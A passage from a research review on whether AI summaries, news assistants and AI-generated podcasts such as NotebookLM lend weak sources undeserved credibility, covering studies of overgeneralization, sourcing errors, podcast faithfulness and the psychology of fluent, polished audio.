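| Invented rewrite 2 | AI tools exaggerate research findings. | The claim now covers all tools and all papers, even those read in full |
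| Invented rewrite 3 | Students shouldn't use AI to summarize research. | A finding has become advice |

None of the rewrites contains a made-up number or study, and each differs only slightly from the one before. But the study can't support the last two, because it had one model rate the wording of papers, not summarize them. Rewrites of the magnesium preprint could drop its "may" and its 30 volunteers in the same way, producing "Magnesium improves sleep" and then "Take magnesium before bed."

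### Losing track of what kind of source it is

A summary can also repeat a claim correctly without making clear that it came from a joke, a politician or a company's marketing department. Some of the best evidence of this comes from news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran with the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

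Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers. Some answers cited a page that didn't support the statement, and others gave no source or one that nobody could verify. Gemini accounted for much of this, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 18%.

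Several answers removed the information a reader would need to judge a claim. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity explained that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now provoke hostile reactions, without indicating that the claim came from a satirical column. Copilot stated as fact that NATO membership offers the best security guarantees in modern history, when its source was an interview with a Czech politician. Journalists at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, complained that the assistants treated social media posts, think tanks and personal blogs as if they were as reliable as established news organizations.

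Gemini also added signs of reliability that its sources didn't justify. In an answer about the Los Angeles fires, it repeatedly attributed its points to CBC News, although none of the five sources it listed was from CBC. The EBU found incorrect or unverifiable attributions of this kind in 54% of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. The journalists had asked for their own organization's reporting where possible, which may have made Gemini more likely to name that organization.

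Only 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact, the failure closest to losing a source's evidential status. Bad sourcing was much more common. In the BBC's own data, the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell to 3%, from 12% in a similar BBC test six months earlier, while the share with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The results also cover only the free versions of the assistants available in May and June 2025. The raters worked for the broadcasters whose journalism the assistants were using, so they had both a reason to be strict and the knowledge to spot mistakes.

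### How far podcasts stray from their sources

A podcast script is longer and looser than a summary, which leaves more room for additions. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had five language models write podcast scripts from 1,500 academic, legal, policy, financial and medical documents. GPT-4o then rated each speaker's turn from 1 to 5 for how well the document supported it. GPT-4o's own scripts scored highest, averaging 3.89. GPT-4o may have favored its own work, but Qwen2.5-72B also rated GPT-4o's scripts above its own.

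Academic papers scored lowest of the five types, averaging 3.38 across the models, while policy documents averaged 4.05. However, the models are now old, and the researchers tested written scripts from their own system, not finished audio from NotebookLM. GPT-4o's ratings also correlated only moderately with those of human raters (0.63).

An unfaithful statement can still be true. In a script that NotebookLM made from "Attention Is All You Need," a famous 2017 paper on the design behind today's language models, the hosts mentioned ChatGPT as part of the paper's legacy. Dutta and colleagues count the remark as unfaithful because the paper predates ChatGPT and couldn't have mentioned it. But listeners still learn something true about the paper's importance. If that made them more confident in the paper, the increase would be legitimate under the definition of credibility laundering used here.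 A crank paper has no such legacy, so a similar remark about it would have to be invented.

The academic papers in this study came from a preprint server, but the researchers didn't check whether the podcast scripts called them preprints. The faithfulness score only penalizes statements that the document doesn't support, so a script could have left this out and still scored a perfect 5. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether podcasts tell listeners a source's status.

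Philip Moons of the University of Leuven, editor of the European Journal of Cardiovascular Nursing, and colleagues used NotebookLM to turn ten of the journal's articles into podcasts and asked the articles' authors to listen to them. The articles were five original studies, two reviews, a patient's perspective, a methods article and a discussion paper, according to Optics & Photonics News' *AI-Generated Podcasts for Science Communication*.

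The European Society of Cardiology (2025) reported that most authors considered the podcasts about their work reliable. They praised the simple explanations, but some also noticed inaccuracies, missing context and hype, with words such as "amazing" and "groundbreaking." Nobody had told them that AI had made the podcasts, and half were surprised to find out. Although they knew the work well, some had assumed from the voices alone that the hosts had a background in nursing or medicine.

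The study was small, and authors may be forgiving when a cheerful podcast praises their paper. Moons also edits the journal that supplied the articles and published the study. Still, the article authors were well placed to notice mistakes, and they rated the podcasts favorably overall.

Ian Flynn of the University of Pittsburgh and Sean Peters of Middlebury College made NotebookLM podcasts from three papers about volcanoes on Mars, according to Pittwire's *AI-generated ‘podcasts’ are useful but prone to errors, says this Pitt researcher*. They liked the plain language and found the analogies creative and fairly accurate. But every podcast contained errors, always near the end. One paper identified a volcanic feature called a spatter cone, and the AI hosts moved from that to liquid water and possible life on Mars, neither of which was among the paper's conclusions. Flynn and Peters thought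 nonexperts might miss other, subtler errors.

Three podcasts are too few to show that endings are usually the worst part. If endings are usually the worst, this may be because lively shows tend to finish on a large question, and a paper about a single volcanic feature doesn't raise one.

### What the hosts add

Giving a podcast tool an empty source shows what the tool itself adds. In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) uploaded a blank one-page PDF to NotebookLM and generated 20 podcasts, most of which sounded convincing.

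Some of the podcasts revealed the template behind the show. In one, a host announced the subject as "topic redacted, awaiting remaining source material." The other host read out what was apparently an instruction to include a detail or quote that listeners would find "memorable or surprising." In another, the hosts followed that instruction, and one said "Chills, right?" about a line they had attributed to the empty document: "The conduit must remain obscured, lest its resonance disrupt the delicate balance."

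A host also reminded listeners that the blank page offered "one particular perspective." If the tool can add this caveat to an empty page, the caveat doesn't show whether a source is strong or weak, though a listener could easily take it as a sign that somebody had considered the source's limitations.

The same is true of much of the hosts' apparent uncertainty. Rettberg notes that they use phrases such as "I think, you know," and come across as friendly rather than arrogant. These phrases make the conversation sound natural, but a listener can't learn from them that a trial was small or had no comparison group, as a reader might from a hedge in a paper. A converted version could therefore contain more tentative language than its source and still convey less about how weak the evidence is. This is a problem for any study that only counts words such as "may" and "might."

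Rettberg also tried four real texts, including papers from a faculty board meeting at the University of Bergen in Norway. The podcast replaced the standard features of formal meeting papers, such as numbered items and recommendations for votes, with those of a chat show. A host also made a false claim easier to picture by inviting listeners to imagine the university's income as a pie chart, with a big slice for student tuition and a smaller one for government funding. That split may describe many American universities, but Norway's public universities get most of their income from the government.

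AI conversion did keep some information about a source's status. When Rettberg uploaded an 1817 edition of Jane Marcet's *Conversations on Chemistry*, the hosts immediately mentioned its age and compared it with modern science, which lets listeners know that the chemistry is out of date. The publication year was at the start of the uploaded text, so the tool may keep such details when they are prominent. A preprint banner at the top of a paper might also be kept, though Rettberg didn't test one.

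In the podcasts Rettberg analyzed, the hosts never objected to a claim in the source. They were enthusiastic about everything and finished by encouraging listeners to stay curious. This constant enthusiasm amounts to a favorable opinion of every source, although Google says the podcasts aren't meant to give the hosts' own opinions.

This is one researcher's close reading of a small set of podcasts, all in the standard Deep Dive format. The critique and debate formats that Google added later might produce more objections. The finding about polish has some other support, though. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence–Driven Audio Learning Materials for Clinician-Educators*, six medical educators rated two styles of NotebookLM podcast from 0 to 3 on several qualities. Every rating for production was 2 or 3, but 11 of the 12 ratings for editorial process, which covers whether anyone had reviewed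 the content, were 0 or 1. These raters separated the two qualities because a form asked about each, and ordinary listeners don't have such a form.

### Human writers exaggerate too

Some of these faults predate AI. Peters and Chin-Yee cite earlier research that found scientists and science reporters also often exaggerated findings. Their human comparison group was unusually careful, since Journal Watch authors are experts writing for other experts. Press officers and marketing departments have stronger reasons to hype a result. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test press releases, so an AI summary might be no worse than the publicity a paper would have received anyway.

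*Reimagining Literature Evaluation Pedagogy Through AI-Generated Podcasts* cites an evaluation in which academics who teach health professionals judged AI podcasts comparable to human ones. In the article's own study, pharmacy students gave presentations evaluating research and then appraised an AI podcast. They identified its limitations, but they had just practiced the skills this required.

Conversion can also make a claim more modest, as in an AI relay study by Ghafouri and Ferrara, where retelling toned down overclaims. This would be welcome for a crank paper's claim that modern physics is over, but the toned-down version might also sound more reasonable than the original.

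Better design can reduce some of the errors. Peters and Chin-Yee found that lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%. Many chatbots don't let users change the temperature, but the companies that build conversion tools can. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest that developers add a hidden instruction to report results in the past tense.

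Dutta and colleagues built a podcast system that checks each turn of the script against the source and has the model rewrite any turn that looks unsupported. The system raised GPT-4o's average score from 4.2 to 4.4 on documents similar to those used to train the checker, and from 4.0 to 4.4 on unfamiliar kinds. The checker sometimes misses unsupported turns or flags accurate ones. It tests only whether the script is faithful to the source, so it doesn't catch false claims in the source itself.

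## Why easy and polished messages are judged more credible

Some of the AI hosts in Rettberg's test sounded convincing while discussing a blank page, so their delivery must have made them convincing. Psychologists usually explain effects like this by processing fluency, or how easy a message feels to take in. Schwarz (2018) argues that people judge whether a statement is true partly by how smoothly their own thinking runs, so they are more likely to accept one that is easy to process.

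### How people mistake ease for truth

Suppose someone listens to the magnesium podcast. The voices are clear and the sentences are short, so it is easy to follow. The listener feels this ease but doesn't notice its cause. Because they are thinking about magnesium, they attribute the ease to the claim about magnesium, which then seems familiar and free of logical problems, and so more likely to be true. If they noticed that the clear voices caused the feeling, they could discount it, and the claim should then seem less likely to be true.

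People mistake ease for credibility because they are more sensitive to the feeling of ease or difficulty than to its source, according to *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court* (Bild, Redman and colleagues, 2021). That feeling can come from many things, including handwriting, print fonts, the clarity of a recording and the familiarity of a speaker's accent, according to *Metacognitive experiences as information* (Schwarz, Jalbert and colleagues, 2021).

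Judging a message by how easy it is to follow is often sensible. As Bild and colleagues point out, convoluted messages are harder to follow than logical ones, and so are arguments that conflict with what a person knows. A passage in a paper may be hard to read because its reasoning is muddled. But an AI tool can write a smooth podcast script from muddled or sound reasoning, so listeners can infer much less about the reasoning from how easy the podcast is to follow.

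Bild and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people claims in colors that were either easy or hard to see against the background. People were less likely to believe the claims that were hard to see.

In 1977, Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino had students rate how true plausible statements seemed on three occasions, two weeks apart. Ratings rose for the statements repeated each time, whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and usually explain it by saying that repeated statements feel familiar and are easier to process. Podcast hosts also repeat a paper's main finding to each other, but an effect found over weeks may not apply to a single ten-minute conversation.

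Pictures can have a similar effect. According to USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), Eryn Newman, a psychologist at the Australian National University, has found that people more readily believe a claim when a photo is added, even if the photo has no bearing on whether the claim is true. For example, a picture of a magnesium tablet is not evidence that magnesium helps people sleep, but it may make that claim easier to imagine. An AI-made documentary can include such pictures throughout.

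An easily pronounced name can be enough to make something seem safer or more trustworthy. Newman et al. (2014) note in a review of earlier work that people think a chemical called Hnegripitrom is more hazardous than one called Magnalroxate. In another experiment, people trusted online sellers less when their usernames were hard to pronounce, even when more objective information about the seller's reputation was available. This suggests that status signals such as preprint notices may not cancel the effect of polish on their own, although a preprint notice is very different from a username.

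### What bad sound does to a speaker

*Good Sound, Good Research* (Newman and Schwarz, 2018) reports the experiments closest to a podcast about research. Newman and Schwarz took two conference talks from YouTube, one on physics and one on engineering, and cut them to two or three minutes. Each of 97 people watched one talk with good sound and the other with poor sound. The viewers thought the talk with poor sound was worse, the speaker less intelligent and less likeable, and the research less important. Newman and Schwarz got similar results from 99 other people with two interviews from NPR's *Science Friday*, one with a geneticist and one with a physicist. USC's announcement doesn't give the size of these differences.

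The rating of the research is the most relevant one here. A poor microphone seems to have counted against the science itself.

In the first experiment by Bild and colleagues, two boys described a visit to the doctor and a trip to the movies, and each listener heard one boy clearly and the other with an echo. Listeners rated the clear recording 4.07 out of 5 for ease of understanding and the echoing one 2.01. The difference in credibility was much smaller. Listeners rated the clear witness 4.07 out of 5 for credibility, reliability and trustworthiness combined, and the echoing witness 3.72.

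Psychologists often express such a gap as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings. Bild and colleagues report a d of 0.32, but their averages and spreads give about 0.40. At 0.40, a random rating of the clear witness would be higher than a random rating of the echoing one about 61% of the time.

Another of their experiments used a court case about a car that had hit a child outside a school. Participants read a summary, rated the driver's guilt from 0 to 100, and then heard a witness for each side say how far away the car had been. They again rated the witness with clearer audio more favorably (3.60 against 3.18, d = 0.55), and their guilt ratings moved toward that witness's side. Audio quality accounted for only about 5% of the variation in how far the guilt ratings moved, and most of the movement came from people who heard the defense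 witness clearly. The analysis covered the 118 of 205 participants who correctly reported both distances, but the difference in witness ratings also appeared in the full sample.

In all these experiments each person heard both good and bad sound, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl (2025), in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment*, avoided this by playing each person only one recording. Brian Scholl, whose Yale laboratory ran the study, got the idea in a video meeting. A close collaborator on an old laptop seemed less compelling than usual, while a colleague Scholl rarely agreed with, speaking from a home recording studio, seemed "somehow more profound," according to Michigan Public's *Speaking into a microphone?*

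One of the recordings was a half-minute statement by an applicant for a sales job. Some people heard a clear version, and others heard a tinny but understandable one that imitated a cheap computer microphone. The clear version made people more willing to hire the applicant, both with a human voice (d = 0.35, 600 people) and with a computer-generated one (d = 0.43, 1,200 people). It also made the applicant seem more intelligent (d = 0.20). *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (Barnstone, 2025) reports that the laboratory also found an effect on credibility.

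Barnstone repeated the hiring experiment with the original recordings and didn't find the effect. The 217 people in the analysis rated the clear-sounding applicant 68 out of 100 and the tinny-sounding one 67, a d of 0.14. This is weaker evidence against the original than it looks, because the margin of error extends to a d of about 0.4. That range includes the original result for the human voice and narrowly excludes the one for the computer voice. Barnstone also excluded 18 people for poor comprehension, who may have been the people the distortion affected most.

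Barnstone found a much larger gap between voices. People rated the human applicant 74 and the computer-generated one 59. If listeners still react this way to synthetic speech, an AI podcast could lose more credibility from its voices than it gains from clean sound. However, the voice in this experiment was plainer than those in current podcast tools.

It is also unclear how much these effects matter outside the laboratory. Lavan, a researcher who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that real job applicants don't usually read their applications aloud, and that employers have more at stake and more to consider than people rating a short clip.

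### A degraded video, and a mix-up in its statistics

Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, ran three experiments with a video of a presenter explaining how viruses work. In the first, 333 people saw either the original or a version with a semitransparent copy of the picture drifting over it. They rated how accurate, authentic and believable the message was. The original averaged 6.2 out of 7 and the altered version 5.8.

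These averages don't fit the statistics printed with them. For credibility, the paper reports p < 0.0001 and a rank-biserial correlation of 0.50. This correlation compares every viewer of one version with every viewer of the other. It is the share of pairs in which the original video got the higher rating, minus the share in which the ghosted video did. For ease of processing, which fell from 86.7 to 57.2 out of 100, the paper reports p = 0.004 and a correlation of only 0.18.

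But ease fell by slightly more than one standard deviation, while credibility fell by only a little over a third of one. Differences of those sizes would normally produce correlations of about 0.55 for ease and 0.2 for credibility. Wegmann and colleagues have almost certainly swapped the two results. If so, the correct figures for credibility are probably 0.18 and p = 0.004, so the effect is real but much smaller than the printed 0.50.

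Viewers may have rated the ghosted version lower because they suspected tampering, rather than because it was harder to watch. About three quarters of those who saw it thought someone had digitally altered the video, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

In the second experiment, with 355 people, neither a milder ghosting effect nor an echo on the speech made the video significantly less credible than the original, although that kind of change to the sound had hurt speakers' credibility in Newman and Schwarz's work. In the third, with 365 people, a version with a synthetic face and voice scored 5.64 for credibility, compared with 6.18 for the original, but viewers rated the two equally easy to process. Credibility can therefore fall without any loss of ease, and Wegmann and colleagues conclude that their results don't support the fluency explanation. However, they measured ease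 with a single slider, which most people set at one end or the other, so they could have missed small differences.

The table also includes two experiments from *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews* (Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues, 2018). Participants watched four simulated Skype interviews, two with freezing pictures and background static, and rated how hirable each candidate was.

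| Experiment | Comparison | People analyzed | Each person got both qualities? | Outcome | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bild and colleagues, first | Enhanced sound or echo | 157 | Yes | Witness credibility | 0.32 (about 0.40 from the averages) |
| Bild and colleagues, third | Ordinary sound or echo | 118 | Yes | Witness credibility | 0.55 |
| Fiechter and colleagues, first | Good or poor connection | 97 | Yes | Hirability | 0.42 |
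| Fiechter and colleagues, second | The same, after a warning | 96 | Yes | Hirability | 0.47 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, human voice | Clear or tinny | 600 | No | Hirability | 0.35 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, computer voice | Clear or tinny | 1,200 | No | Hirability | 0.43 |
| Barnstone | Clear or tinny | 217 | No | Hirability | 0.14, not significant |
| Wegmann and colleagues, first | Original or ghosted video | 333 | No | Message credibility | About 0.37, from the averages |

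### A penalty for bad production or a bonus for polish?

The "good" version in most of these experiments was an ordinary clean recording. The results therefore show that people mark down bad production, but not that they rate studio-quality recordings above ordinary ones. AI conversion usually starts with a legible PDF, not a recording with static or a frozen picture, and no study in the table compares a legible PDF with another format.

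Bild and colleagues' first experiment comes closest to testing polish, because they removed background noise from the good recording and brightened the boy's voice. But they had no unedited version to compare it with, so the whole difference could have come from the echo. Separating the effects of polish and echo would require comparing degraded, ordinary and polished versions of the same recording. If the polished version scored no higher than the ordinary one, we could infer little about AI podcasts from these results.

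Polish may also have had little room to raise scores in Wegmann and colleagues' experiments. The plain video of a presenter already scored 6.2 out of 7, so better lighting could hardly have raised its score much. A video about a crank theory would start with a lower score, which leaves more room for an increase.

One result suggests that differences in sound matter even when nobody has deliberately degraded a recording. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), 46 people rated spoken responses and their audio quality. When a person's rating of the audio was one standard deviation higher, their rating of the response was about 7.8 points higher. But people who like an answer may also rate its audio more highly, so this correlation can't show which rating influenced the other.

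The credibility gained from polish might also depend on contrast. Newman and other researchers later found that photos make claims more believable mainly when the same person sees some claims with photos and others without. Contrast seems to matter less for sound quality, since Walter-Terrill and colleagues found an effect when each person heard only one recording. But the two studies that found no such effect, Barnstone's and Wegmann and colleagues', also used one recording per person. If contrast matters, an AI podcast should gain the most credibility when people also hear amateur recordings, and this advantage should shrink as AI tools make all podcasts equally polished.

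However, conversion changes the wording as well as the sound. The microphone experiments kept the words identical, whereas a podcast tool replaces "a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in 30 adults" with plainer language. Plainer language could do much more than a better microphone to make a message easy to take in, so the table may understate the effect of conversion. Some of that effect would come from better understanding and so wouldn't count as laundering, but the fluency experiments can't show how much, because they kept the wording fixed.

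People may also trust polished messages because they take polish as a sign of effort or money. Fiechter and colleagues suggest that their participants may have seen a bad connection as a sign that the candidate hadn't prepared. Similarly, a documentary has traditionally needed a crew and a budget, so viewers could reasonably assume that somebody thought the subject was worth the money. AI tools make that inference unreliable. Telling viewers that software produced a documentary in a few minutes should remove its extra credibility if that came from an assumption about money, but should have less effect if it came from ease, because the documentary would still be just as easy to watch.

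### When people discount the ease

According to the fluency account, the effect should weaken once people notice why a message feels easy or difficult. Fiechter and colleagues tested this in their second experiment. Before the first interview, participants were told that research had shown video and audio quality can affect assessments of candidates, and were asked to try not to let it bias them. Participants still rated candidates with a good connection 6.91 out of 10 and those with a poor one 6.35, almost the same ratings as unwarned participants gave.

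Earlier attempts to make people aware of fluency had worked in some experiments but not in others. Participants in this experiment also had to press a button at random moments while watching, which may have left them less attention for correcting their judgments. A warning about polish would be harder to act on than one about bad connections, because viewers can see when a picture freezes but have no obvious sign that a podcast is smoother than it should be.

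Knowing the subject should also help people judge credibility. People rely on ease most when they know little about a subject, according to research that Wegmann and colleagues cite. Wegmann's team chose virology partly because few viewers would know enough to check the claims. A sleep researcher would probably judge the magnesium podcast by the 30 volunteers in the underlying study. Most listeners couldn't do that, and nor could most readers of the preprint, though the readers would at least see the banner.

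The evidence on motivation is less clear. Bild and colleagues played 128 people one clear recording and one with an echo, and tested their memory after each. People remembered less from the recording with the echo, correctly recognizing 66% of true statements about it, compared with 72% for the clear one, and wrongly accepting 38% of false statements, compared with 32%. The difference was large when the echo came first, before anyone knew there would be a test, and close to zero when it came second. Bild and colleagues suggest that people who expected a test made the effort to overcome the echo. But the same pattern would appear if the echo reduced memory by the same amount in either position and people did better on the second recording, with or without an echo, because they expected a test.

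Winkielman, Jasko and Yoo (2025) review how people's responses to fluency depend on their expectations about ease, their beliefs about what effort means, and their goals. With AI podcasts, a listener's goals could strengthen or weaken the effect of fluency. A patient deciding whether to take magnesium has a reason to look past the presentation, while someone who sells magnesium has a reason not to.

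Other fluency effects have a mixed record. Several groups failed to replicate the finding that hard-to-read text makes people think or learn better, and Fiechter and colleagues cite these failures as a reason to expect fluency effects to be "fickle." Those experiments measured reasoning and learning, not credibility. Accents are a closer comparison. Researchers who repeated a British experiment with Polish-accented speakers found that the accent did not affect how true listeners thought their statements were. But in *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners rated speakers as less competent and less warm when they had to work harder to understand them.

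### Whether audio and video persuade more than text

In 1976, Shelly Chaiken and Alice Eagly gave people an easy or difficult version of the same persuasive message in writing, on audiotape or on videotape. The easy version persuaded people most on video and least in writing, but the difficult version persuaded them most in writing, probably because readers could slow down and go back. People also understood the difficult version better in writing.

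AI tools usually make a document easier to understand and turn it into audio or video, the media in which the experiment's easy message was most persuasive. But a podcast won't necessarily persuade people more than the paper it is based on, because the paper is a difficult message in writing, the medium that suited difficult messages best. The experiment shows more clearly that reading a dense paper aloud would be a poor way to promote it, and that much of a podcast's persuasiveness may come from simplifying the paper.

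More recent work found only a small advantage for video. In two experiments with 7,609 Americans, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared people who watched political videos with people who read the same content as text. The viewers were more likely to believe that the events shown had really happened, but their attitudes and intentions differed only slightly from the readers'. Real footage of an event is at least some evidence that it took place. An AI-made video about a magnesium trial has no footage of the trial, so viewers would be wrong to treat its pictures as a record of what happened.

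## Do converted versions get higher credibility ratings?

Converted versions sometimes get higher credibility ratings, but no experiment has shown that AI conversion gives a weak source credibility it doesn't deserve. In the experiment that came closest, readers found AI-rewritten texts more credible, but the rewriting had also changed what the texts claimed. In another, a misleading AI podcast spread false beliefs about as well as a misleading article did. People who heard AI podcasts on debated topics changed their opinions about as much as people who looked at search results.

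### Simpler summaries of good papers

Some early evidence came from 2024 experiments with GPT-4 that used papers from PNAS, a leading American science journal. PNAS authors write both an abstract for other scientists and a "significance statement" for everyone else. Their statements were only slightly simpler than their abstracts. When GPT-4 wrote new statements from the same abstracts, the difference more than doubled.

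Readers of the simple GPT-4 statements rated the scientists as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent, than readers of the more complex human-written statements did. In another experiment, readers of the GPT-4 versions understood the science better and could describe it in more detail in their own words.

Complex writing seems to make scientists look more intelligent but less trustworthy. A study that averaged the two ratings into one credibility score would have missed this difference. An AI podcast that uses simpler language could therefore make a researcher seem more trustworthy but less expert.

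The papers had appeared in a selective journal, and people who understand a good paper better have good reason to trust it more, so these results don't show that AI summaries make weak sources seem more credible. The experiments also compared AI summaries with human-written summaries, not with the papers themselves.

### A hundred AI retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) gave Google's language model Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and asked it to pass on the important parts to the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model received only that message, with the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. The model then rewrote the last message for a human reader. The researchers ran the whole chain 100 times for each starting text.

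One starting text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. On average, about nine of the 26 details that Ghafouri and Ferrara tracked remained at the end, and most of the others were lost in the first 20 steps. The city's name always remained, and the cost usually did. But half of the hedges disappeared after one step, and half of the quotes and percentages within three. A podcast tool that drafts and rewrites a script only a few times could therefore lose the same kinds of detail.

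In the original, a councilman who had voted against the library plan argued that its budget was likely to grow, and mentioned an earlier parks project that had run 40% over. The relayed version, which people later read, did not attribute the argument to him and presented it as a forecast that the library project itself faced "potential budget overruns of up to 40%." It also gave a start date of January 2024, although the original said only January.

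About 200 people read either the original or the relayed version and answered four factual questions. Readers of the original got 81% right, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. The relayed version no longer contained two of the four answers, so the lower score doesn't show that it was harder to remember. On the two questions it could still answer, 78% and 88% of its readers were correct. They also rated the information as less sufficient than readers of the original did (2.86 out of 7, against 3.49).

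For a second test, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. The originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 relay steps, all ten had settled near 4.4. Hedged texts gained up to 1.8 points and overconfident ones lost up to 2.6. The tone of a relayed text therefore gave almost no indication of how sure the original had sounded.

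### What readers thought of the retold texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed about 200 people one of the hedged texts and one of the overconfident ones. Each person saw either both originals or both relayed versions and rated their agreement with six statements on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Statement | Hedged text, original | Hedged text, relayed | Overconfident text, original | Overconfident text, relayed |
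|---|---|---|---|---|
| The author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| I trust the information | 3.56 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 4.36 |
| The text is convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| The author's level of confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| I would consider using sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| I would share this | 3.19 | 4.20 | 3.10 | 3.65 |

Every rating rose significantly except willingness to use sweeteners, which stayed the same for one text and fell slightly for the other (p = .06). Ghafouri and Ferrara suggest that a text sounds more authoritative when an AI relays it, but doesn't become equally persuasive about real decisions. The texts themselves point to a simpler explanation.

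The hedged original described any connection between sweeteners and weight as hypothetical. In the relayed version, sweeteners "may not be as effective as many hope" because people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. A reader who believed this should be less willing to use sweeteners, and the ratings moved in that direction. Readers may therefore have been doing what the text implied, so the lack of a rise in intention to use sweeteners doesn't show that they resisted it.

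The overconfident original called its results "certain and beyond question." After the relay, only one mild sentence remained, which said that people use sweeteners as sugar substitutes to help them eat fewer calories and manage their weight. Hardly anyone would dispute that, so readers had good reason to trust it more than the original. Because the promise of weight loss was gone, the sentence gave them no new reason to buy sweeteners.

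The hedged text comes closer to credibility laundering. The original mentioned only "scattered observations," but the relayed version began with "Recent research suggests." It also turned the original's suggestion that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere" into a statement about how people typically eat. The relay added no evidence for either change, yet readers rated the author 0.64 points more credible and were a full point more willing to share the text.

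Even here, the original is a poor baseline. It opened with the claim that it was "perhaps theoretically possible" to view sweeteners as "vague alternatives to sugar," and even cautious researchers don't write this way. Some of the rise in credibility probably came from removing this strange wording, so a real preprint with ordinary hedges might have gained less.

Readers also saw only one relayed version of each text, although Ghafouri and Ferrara had produced 100. Another chain might have ended with a version that kept the doubts or added a worse claim. The results therefore show that readers preferred these two rewrites, but are weaker evidence about AI rewriting in general.

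Of their five reader studies, only the sweetener experiment measured credibility. In the other four, relayed versions did worse on many of the questions. Readers rated a relayed text about data privacy 4.85 out of 7 for presenting different perspectives fairly, compared with 5.90 for the original. The drop was larger for a text about controversial campus speakers, from 6.46 to 4.46. Readers also found relayed social media posts less genuine. According to the paper's abstract, people found relayed content more polished, but none of the survey questions in its appendix was about polish. Readers can evidently notice some of what AI rewriting removes, at least when asked.

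### A misleading podcast and a misleading article

The relay experiment used only text. *AI-Podcast Misinformation* compared text with audio, using false claims about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Its 500 participants formed five groups. A control group heard a neutral podcast, one group read a misleading article, and three heard a misleading AI-generated podcast, two of them after a warning.

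Without a warning, the podcast and the article increased false beliefs by comparable amounts. This is evidence against the idea that synthetic hosts give a false claim a large advantage. But a misleading article is presumably easy to read already, so converting it to audio may increase belief less than converting a dense scientific paper would.

The "comparable" results could also differ by an amount too small for the study to detect. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people. A comparison between two groups of that size will usually detect a difference of 0.4 standard deviations but will often miss a smaller one. Many of the effects in the sound-quality experiments were about that size, so the study could have missed a credibility gain from podcasts as large as the gain from better sound. The study also measured beliefs about sunscreen and had no accurate article or podcast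 on the subject, so it can't show whether audio made people worse at telling good information from bad.

The two warnings were about AI in general. The "passive" one explained how AI-generated information can deceive people, and the "active" one added an educational activity. In an earlier study, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, participants read a warning of this kind, a 301-word passage called "The Limitations of AI Technology," which explained that AI tools can be biased and invent statistics, quotes and studies.

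Both warnings reduced the sunscreen podcast's effect on beliefs, but neither eliminated it. Only the passive warning significantly lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, which is a little odd because the active warning contained the same explanation and more. *Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested both warnings with 400 people, who read either a neutral article or an AI-written one with similar false claims about sunscreen. In that study, both warnings lowered general trust, and the active one had larger effects. The extra activity may work better with text than with audio, or the difference between the studies may be due to chance.

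### AI podcasts and search results

In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied how search engine results pages (SERPs) and AI-generated podcasts affect opinions. Each of the 483 American participants considered one of six questions, such as whether obesity is a disease or whether abortion should be legal. They all viewed a page of search results, topped by a short AI overview, and listened to a NotebookLM podcast made from the same results, in either order. The material leaned toward yes, leaned toward no, or was balanced. Participants rated their attitude from −3 to +3 before the first medium, between the two, and after the second.

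The study's main finding, that people who heard the podcast first changed their attitudes more, is based on a coefficient that doesn't measure attitude change (−0.376 for seeing the search results first, p = .034).

The statistical model estimates how much the podcast-first and search-first groups differed in their initial attitudes, in how their attitudes changed after the first medium, and in how they changed after the second. The coefficient of −0.376 is the difference in initial attitudes, which can exist even if the order of the media had no effect. For example, if one group started at 0.4 and the other at 0, and both then moved up by 0.3, the initial difference would be 0.4 even though both groups' attitudes changed by the same amount.

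Wang and colleagues partly acknowledge this. They report that the differences in attitude change were not significant, and conclude that the order of the media "primarily influenced baseline attitudes." But a podcast can't influence an attitude that people reported before hearing it, so the two groups most likely differed by chance. The share of people who changed their attitude was also almost the same in both groups, at 58% of those who heard the podcast first and 59% of those who searched first.

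The table shows their comparisons of slanted and balanced material, measured by how much more favorable people became after the slanted material than after the balanced material. A negative number means they became less favorable after the slanted material than after the balanced material.

| Medium | Material in favor | Material against |
|---|---|---|
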